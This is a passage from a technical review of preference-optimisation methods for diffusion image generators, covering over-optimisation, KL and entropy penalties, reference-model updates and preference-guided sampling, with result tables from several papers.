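$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\!\cdot g^l}$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. The guarantee is then only approximate, and much depends on $\mu$. At the output, each gradient is simply the network's error in predicting the noise. If the two errors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the formula gives $\lambda = 2$ at $\mu = 0$, which would double the rejected image's influence unless the code caps it. At $\mu = 0.8$ it gives 0.4.

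The safeguard kept the preferred image's error under control while the margin still grew. Fu and colleagues report better automatic scores for preference, aesthetics and fit to the prompt on SD 1.5, SDXL and the larger generator Ovis-U1. The method keeps the reference model in the loss but also directly limits the error on preferred images, which the reference model does not do.

### Prolonged training on the model's own images

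*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2025) fine-tuned SD 1.5 on 4,000 prompts with D3PO and SPO, which both generate new pairs during training. PickScore ranked the images for D3PO, and a version of PickScore for noisy images ranked them for SPO.

In prolonged D3PO training, the reward first fell steeply and then climbed quickly. Image quality declined in both phases, and the model eventually made repetitive, noisy pictures with high scores. SPO also failed, but its reward dropped and never recovered. Only the D3PO run fits the definition of over-optimisation, which requires the proxy reward to keep rising.

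Shekhar and colleagues did not see this pattern with Diffusion-DPO, which they trained on about 800,000 human-labelled examples. They think the larger dataset prevented early overfitting. It may matter as much that Diffusion-DPO cannot test new images against a reward model, and the experiment changed both factors at once. Fu and colleagues did see Diffusion-DPO deteriorate, but they tracked denoising errors rather than a reward curve.

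All three methods have a reference model in their losses. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the KL term reduces reward hacking in diffusion models but does not solve it. They blame the limited variety of the pretrained model, and add a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With strength $\gamma$, the optimum becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta(1+\gamma)}\right)$$

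so the term flattens the reference distribution and also raises the effective penalty coefficient.

Flattening the reference weakens the defence against exploits, because a KL penalty protects against them only if they are rare in the reference model. In the example with three kinds of image, the optimum contains 21% exploits when $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the value Shekhar and colleagues chose for SPO. An ordinary KL penalty with the same effective coefficient, $\beta = 4$, would leave 0.04%.

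A diffusion model cannot reach the flattened optimum. The entropy of a Gaussian step depends only on its width, which the noise schedule sets, and training moves only its centre. The entropy of a whole denoising path is therefore constant. The method does change the loss on each pair. The margin responds $1+\gamma$ times as strongly to the trained network's errors, so pairs lose their influence sooner, as they would with a larger $\beta$. The reference network's errors also count for relatively less. Separating these effects would require a run with $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta$ increased by the original factor of $1+\gamma$.

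The table shows results on 500 validation prompts. The last column is the root-mean-square pixel difference between images for the same prompt.

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | CLIP | Pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | – | – | – | – | 0.375 |
| D3PO | 20.31 | 5.05 | −0.21 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| D3PO with entropy term | 20.59 | 4.85 | 0.00 | 0.271 | 0.305 |
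| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 | 4.71 | 0.14 | 0.263 | 0.374 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy term | 21.01 | 4.72 | 0.33 | 0.266 | 0.430 |
| SPO | 20.92 | 4.70 | 0.19 | 0.249 | 0.445 |
| SPO with entropy term | 21.30 | 4.68 | 0.59 | 0.275 | 0.438 |

Training with D3PO removed about a third of the untuned model's pixel-level variety, and the entropy term recovered just under half of that loss. Diffusion-DPO removed almost none. Pixel differences are a weak measure of variety because raising the contrast of every image also increases them, so they may overstate the variety of SPO's images.

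The entropy term improved PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP for all three methods, but it lowered D3PO's aesthetic score. Shekhar and colleagues tuned both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the versions with the entropy term and left the original methods at their default settings, so some of the gain may come from a better $\beta$. In a study with 300 prompts, ten participants found images from the new versions at least 6% more diverse, with little change in how well they fit the prompt.

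They also varied $\beta$ for SPO while keeping $\gamma = 3$. PickScore was high at low values of $\beta$ and fell steeply as $\beta$ increased, as one would expect from a stronger penalty. The training reward was also based on PickScore, so the sweep cannot show whether the low values of $\beta$ led to reward hacking.

### When rejected images become more likely

Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, report what looks like the opposite of displacement. They trained D3PO on three rewards, and $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ for the rejected images kept rising with all three. They warn that such training could make distorted or violent images more common.

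This result probably differs from Fu and colleagues' because they used a fixed dataset of pairs, while D3PO's images come from the model in training. The average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over a model's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference, which grows as the model drifts, whatever it is learning to draw. Half of D3PO's samples are rejected ones, so the rising curve is better evidence of drift than of a growing tendency to make bad images.

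Their method, RDPO, adds a penalty when a rejected step has become more likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\Psi = \min\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\right)$$

The margin should fall when $\Psi$ is negative, so $\lambda\Psi$ should be added to it. The published loss subtracts $\lambda\Psi$, which would reward the behaviour that Wu and colleagues want to prevent, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The term effectively penalises drift in the rejected half of the model's own samples, which makes it closer to an explicit KL penalty than anything in the original DPO loss.

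Wu and colleagues added the penalty to three existing methods and used them to train models on prompts about common animals. TailorPO, one of the three, ranks noisy images by the score of the clean image that the network predicts from each.

| Method | Aesthetic score | With penalty | ImageReward | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 6.46 | 7.33 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| SPO | 5.89 | 6.54 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
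| TailorPO | 6.66 | 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

Each score is the reward the model was trained on, so the penalty helped the optimiser reach a higher proxy reward. The table does not show whether the images were better by any other standard. A longer run, with 30,000 samples instead of 10,000, has the same limit. In that run, the reward collapsed for D3PO and SPO, so their optimisation failed. RDPO's reward kept rising, which is compatible with reward hacking.

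Scores on rewards not used in training are more informative. The first row of the next table gives the untuned model's scores. The other rows show how much each score changed when Wu and colleagues trained RDPO on a single reward.

| Model | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model (score) | 5.61 | 0.69 | 27.77 | 20.51 |
| Trained on aesthetic score (change) | +1.72 | +0.43 | +0.22 | +0.06 |
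| Trained on ImageReward (change) | +0.53 | +0.77 | +0.53 | +0.30 |
| Trained on HPSv2 (change) | −0.27 | +0.30 | +0.52 | +0.14 |
| Trained on PickScore (change) | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.16 | +0.51 |

Eleven of the twelve held-out scores rose, all except the aesthetic score after training on HPSv2. These results suggest that the runs ended before serious over-optimisation, although preference models share errors. There are no matching runs without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the reason.

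Wu and colleagues also took models trained on animal prompts and tested them on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The untuned model had an aesthetic score of 5.28. D3PO scored 5.20 and SPO 5.17, so training with either method slightly lowered the score on unfamiliar prompts. TailorPO-G, a variant of TailorPO on which RDPO builds, scored 5.32, and RDPO scored 5.77. RDPO also changes how it scores intermediate steps, so the gap between RDPO and TailorPO-G is not due to the penalty alone.

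The penalty has its own coefficient to tune. Values of 10, 100 (the default) and 10,000 all improved on the baseline at some point in training, but the model trained with 10,000 collapsed after about 175 steps.

The same experiments compared DPO with reinforcement learning on one base model. On the animal prompts, the policy gradient method DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.57 and D3PO reached 6.46. DDPO was also slightly ahead on ImageReward (0.99 against 0.95), while D3PO was ahead on PickScore (20.40 against 20.24). The differences on Pick-a-Pic prompts were also small, and some favoured DDPO while others favoured D3PO.

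DDPO has no KL penalty, so D3PO's reference model did not lower the reward much at this length of training. The comparison does not show whether the reference model protected image quality, because each score is again the training reward. It also does not show how DPO compares with reinforcement learning that has a KL penalty.

### The learning rate, β and a moving reference

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* includes an ablation that tests DPO's implicit penalty. The researchers thought Diffusion-DPO kept SD 1.5 too close to the pretrained model, so they tried several ways to let it move further away. The table gives win rates against the untuned model, averaged over five automatic scores.

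| Change to Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 5000$) | 69.4% |
| $\beta$ lowered to 1,000 | 69.5% |
| Learning rate raised from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ | 24.4% |
| Reference updated, and reset to the pretrained model after too much drift | 69.6% |
| Full method | 78.8% |

Cutting $\beta$ fivefold changed almost nothing, while raising the learning rate fivefold destroyed the model. This is partly because AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect. At the start of training, $\beta$ does little more than scale the loss. It restrains the model only later, when margins have grown large enough that pairs contribute little to the gradient.

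In these runs of 1,000 steps, the low learning rate probably did more than $\beta$ to keep the model near the reference. At the higher learning rate, including the reference model in the loss did not prevent collapse. Developers who use a large $\beta$ for protection may therefore be getting that protection from a low learning rate and a short run. This evidence comes from one ablation on one generator, and the collapse across all five scores may be a failure of optimisation rather than reward hacking.

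The full method periodically replaces the reference with the current model, for example every 32 steps. Without a limit, frequent updates made the images degenerate, because a damaged reference could no longer restrain the model. The method therefore estimates how far the reference has moved from the pretrained generator by comparing their denoising errors on a few preferred images. Once the estimate passes a threshold (0.005 for SD 1.5), the reference stays fixed for the rest of training. With this limit, reference updates alone raised the average win rate from 69.4% to 76.8%.

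The remaining gain comes from giving more weight to noisy steps. The method samples those steps more often and multiplies their implicit rewards by up to 2 or 3. Sampling them more often without updating the reference lowered the win rate to 67.8%. The researchers warn that giving later steps too little weight can make the model degenerate, because the same weight controls the implicit KL penalty. This is consistent with the problems Liu and colleagues had with Flow-DPO's time-dependent coefficient.

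All these win rates come from automatic scores. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the full method improved PickScore most, to a win rate of 90%. The paper's main results don't include human ratings or a measure of variety. Moving the reference further from the pretrained model could have reduced variety without lowering any of the five scores.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, keep the pretrained model in the loss throughout training. In their method, Diffusion Nash preference optimisation, the model generates pairs, a judge picks the winner of each, and the loss compares the new model with both its previous version and the pretrained one. Staying near the previous version keeps training stable, while staying near the pretrained model is meant to reduce reward hacking.

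The method maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward without limits. If $\tau$ is the coefficient for the pretrained model, the theoretical end point satisfies

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(x \succ p^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $P(x \succ p^*)$ is the chance that image $x$ beats a random image from the final model. This chance lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the ratio between two images' probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.2$ the factor is 148. In the example with three kinds of image, exploits start out 9,000 times rarer than ordinary images, so they would still be at least 60 times rarer at the end, however much the judge overrated them.

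This bound does not carry over to the trained model. An earlier language-model method uses a regression loss with a finite target for each pair, but Hu and colleagues replace it with DPO's logistic loss, which has no finite target. They report that their method outperforms existing preference methods on SD 1.5 and SDXL, but a comparison with $\tau = 0$ would be needed to support the claim that the pretrained anchor reduces reward hacking.

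### Guidance in place of longer training

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* addresses overfitting. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a diffusion model on eight clusters of points and labelled four of the clusters as preferred. Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution, and after long training the samples collapsed onto a few modes.

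They propose training the model only lightly and amplifying the result during generation. Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) combines the predictions of the two networks at every step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives the DPO model. Annealed importance guidance corresponds to weights below 1, which pull the images back towards the pretrained model, whereas PGD normally uses weights above 1 to move them further away. Under the approximation used for annealed importance guidance, a weight of $w$ changes the effective coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/w$. PGD can therefore strengthen the optimisation after training, without the damage that further training can do to the network.

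A second version, contrastive PGD, drops the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the generator on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and uses the difference between their predictions as the guidance. Each copy can lower its loss only by getting better at denoising the images it is trained on, so the kind of displacement Fu and colleagues saw cannot arise in training.

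Averaged over six scores and two sets of prompts, the win rates against the untuned model were:

| Method | SDXL | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released Diffusion-DPO model | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| Contrastive PGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |

PGD and DPO perform equally well on SD 1.5, although the paper describes PGD as consistently better. Contrastive PGD was better than DPO on both generators. Its guidance also partly reversed the damage in the released SPO model for SDXL, raising that model's win rate on CLIP from 33% to 54% on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

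The researchers also varied the guidance weight $w$ on SDXL, and the results resemble an over-optimisation curve for an image model trained on preferences. PickScore, CLIP and HPSv3 scores generally rose until $w$ reached about 6, then fell. They fell less for models trained for 300 steps than for models trained for up to 2,000, which the researchers attribute to early stopping. Larger weights also made images less natural, and very large ones made the results chaotic.

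The decline may occur because the implicit reward stops tracking quality under strong optimisation, as any proxy can, or because the combined prediction leaves the range in which the two networks' outputs are sensible. Comparing the guided images with samples from a model trained to the same strength would help to distinguish these causes.

Like annealed importance guidance, PGD doubles the computation for each image. The researchers therefore trained a single network to reproduce the predictions of contrastive PGD. This network won most often in a three-way comparison on automatic scores.
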